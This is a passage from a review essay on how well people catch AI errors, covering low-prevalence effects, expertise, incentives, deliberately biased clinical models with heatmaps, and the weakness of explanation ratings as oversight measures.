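Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these included, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They also raised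 slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), but this difference was not significant. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but if that had made them less careful, they should have missed more cancers there.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated.

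If a model is rarely wrong, people checking it might become more willing to accept its predictions, whether right or wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw reasoning traces accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. If rare mistakes led them to accept 95% of correct answers, and their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) stayed the same, they would accept about 86% of wrong ones. The experiment would then have measured that ability correctly but greatly underestimated the share of wrong answers they would accept in real use.

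This is an extrapolation, because participants in the experiments searched for things like tumours and weapons, not AI mistakes. Dell'Acqua tested a closer case in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them recommendations from AI of varying quality. According to the abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than recruiters with worse AI.

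Feedback may make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they were right. People who keep learning that the model was right may therefore become less careful than people who seldom find out. Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in a condition with 10% prevalence where individuals already missed more than half the targets.

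Some systems do show people many mistakes, because they pass people only the cases the model is unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong about 76 of the 122 cases it passed to people (62%), so an experiment with a 50% error rate would not have exaggerated how often they saw mistakes. People who saw the model's outputs still adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

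### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia will make the same mistake about many older patients. An explanation could be especially useful for repeated errors like this, since a doctor who works out the pattern can watch for it in later cases. An experiment with only a few cases gives people little chance to do this, so it may underestimate how much explanations help over months of use.

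But people can also learn the AI's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people took on less of an AI's bias when they were warned that it could make errors. Noticing some errors evidently wasn't enough to protect people, since 81.6% of participants who weren't warned still said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 93% of those who were warned. People who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

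A model's mistakes can also change when a new hospital adopts it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) points out that chest X-ray models perform about as well as radiologists on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Its authors knew of no earlier study that had tested whether explanations reveal individual errors at a different hospital better than the model's own confidence does. If confidence works just as well, a hospital could display it instead of an explanation.

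### Novices and professionals

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices and nearly half used tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. Eleven of the studies acknowledged these limitations.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers. Both groups used a language model that was right 80% of the time to help them judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. The figures for correct suggestions are calculated from the published averages.

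| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions followed, tutors | Wrong suggestions followed, online workers | Correct suggestions followed, tutors | Correct suggestions followed, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 66% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| With highlighted words | 65% | 79% | 80% | 90% |
| With written reasons | 75% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| With both | 72% | 84% | 84% | 92% |

The tutors were more reluctant than the online workers to take advice, following fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ between 0.3 and 0.5 for both groups in every condition. Their training may not have helped them much in checking advice, since without AI they were no more accurate than the online workers (70% against 71%).

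Written reasons made people follow more wrong suggestions (p = 0.004), and the average rose among both online workers and tutors. A study of online workers alone would have shown the correct direction of this effect but overestimated how many wrong suggestions tutors follow.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The two groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so the experienced readers' advantage with wrong ones doesn't look like general reluctance to take advice.

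Professionals can also make too little use of good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI was also correct, and less likely to correct a mistake after good advice. An experiment with novices may therefore exaggerate both the harm and the benefit of AI advice for professionals.

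Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at using AI for it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams' skill at answering questions did not predict how well they used AI. The AI misled them on only 1.7% of the questions they had initially answered correctly, but the rate rose above 10% when several AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

### Real and simulated AI

Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI. In a simulation, researchers prepare the predictions themselves and present them as a model's output. They can choose which predictions are wrong, show every participant the same mistakes, and change an explanation without changing the prediction. Baer and colleagues needed this control to vary only the faithfulness of the explanations.

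Mistakes that researchers plant in an experiment may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's mistakes. A real model might fail mostly on blurred images, where a doctor would already be cautious, while a researcher might plant errors in clear ones. Explanations written for an experiment may also differ from real ones. Bansal and colleagues wrote equally polished arguments for right and wrong answers, but a real system's explanations might become vague or contradictory when it is wrong.

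Experiments with prepared cases also can't show how users affect the model's accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators used a real AI system while scanning the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, a variation that would not have appeared if everyone had judged the same stored images. Its advice did not improve the operators' decisions about biopsies. These figures are rough because there were only five patients.

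### Stakes and time

Participants in experiments have less to lose than doctors or recruiters, so they may check AI predictions less carefully. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how much financial incentives change this. They asked people about obscure visual details in films, allowed them to decline to answer, and offered some of them AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, they reminded half of them, before every question, that a right answer would earn them money and a wrong one would cost them money.

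| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, no money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3) and were right more often, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Experiments without incentives may therefore overestimate how readily people accept bad advice, though small payments removed only part of the effect. The experiment didn't test explanations, and ten cents is a much smaller stake than a patient's health. Real responsibility doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real.

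Most experiments are also too short to show how people's reliance on a system develops, a question Raees and Papangelis call under-explored. Users might gradually learn where a model fails, or they might stop checking. Big Think reports that recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment improved over time with lower-quality AI but not with higher-quality AI. The experiment covered only 44 résumés, so this result is little evidence of what happens after a year.

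### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large test of explanations as a safeguard against biased AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

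Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to the trial's registration on MedPath.

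The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see predictions alone. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. For example, the pneumonia model's heatmaps marked bones outside the lungs, because bone density reveals age. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI predictions | Accuracy | Change from 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval for the change |
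|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than clinicians without heatmaps, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy that clinicians without heatmaps lost. According to The Hospitalist, this loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

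Jabbour said the researchers had meant the faults in the heatmaps to be obvious and were surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased models. Highlighted bones look like a warning only to a clinician who knows what a heatmap represents. The participants were also fairly young and took part through a web survey, and radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. Each participant saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to discover a pattern. The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps don't reliably protect clinicians who encounter a biased model for the first time, but it doesn't show whether training or longer use would help.

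### Other studies of medical professionals

Other medical studies also suggest that heatmaps provide little benefit beyond the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

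In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the AI's false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses of any explanation. The best method combined a box around the relevant area with a written report, but 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so one unusually misleading image could have changed the ranking.

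*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image being read than when explanations showed general prototypes. The radiologists were also more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is good. The paper also cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

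Explanations of a model's uncertainty may work better than explanations of its prediction. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells using a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the uncertainty then raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones that the model was unsure about. The reported improvement doesn't extend to mistakes the model made with low uncertainty, which users have the least reason to question. The sample of five experts is also too small to support firm conclusions.

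*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. The AI may have failed on the hardest cases, which clinicians would also have found difficult alone, so this gap may not be evidence of the same problem. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this weakness in their heatmap comparison by randomly assigning which clinicians saw heatmaps.

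### When a measure becomes a target

Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on a score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so agreeing with the AI always counted as a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance. A designer who used that accuracy score to choose between explanations would favour the most persuasive one, whether or not it helped people recognise the AI's mistakes.

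Ratings create a similar problem. The review that describes the neurosurgeons also includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. A hospital that chose explanations by such ratings might well pick heatmaps, the method with the most false diagnoses in the study of physicians.

Official guidance can recommend explanations as a safeguard before anyone has shown that they work. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Yet when Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians biased models with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the predictions, the clinicians still relied on the models. The presence of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that clinicians will catch errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*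 (2024) notes that legislation often requires effective human oversight, although it remains unclear what makes oversight effective.

A developer asked to prove that a system is understandable would also have many scores to choose from. Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications, in a talk that Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise in *Explainability in Focus*. Unless a rule specifies the measure and the test conditions, a developer can pick whichever score makes the system look best.

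A stricter rule could require measuring how many errors people catch in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely slip cases with known answers into radiologists' workload as a quality check. A hospital could do the same with wrong AI predictions, recording each clinician's decision before and after the advice. It would have to add these cases slowly, since frequent mistakes would make clinicians more alert than usual, and keep the false results out of patients' records. A precise estimate would therefore take a long time, because even with 50 planted errors, a false acceptance rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.
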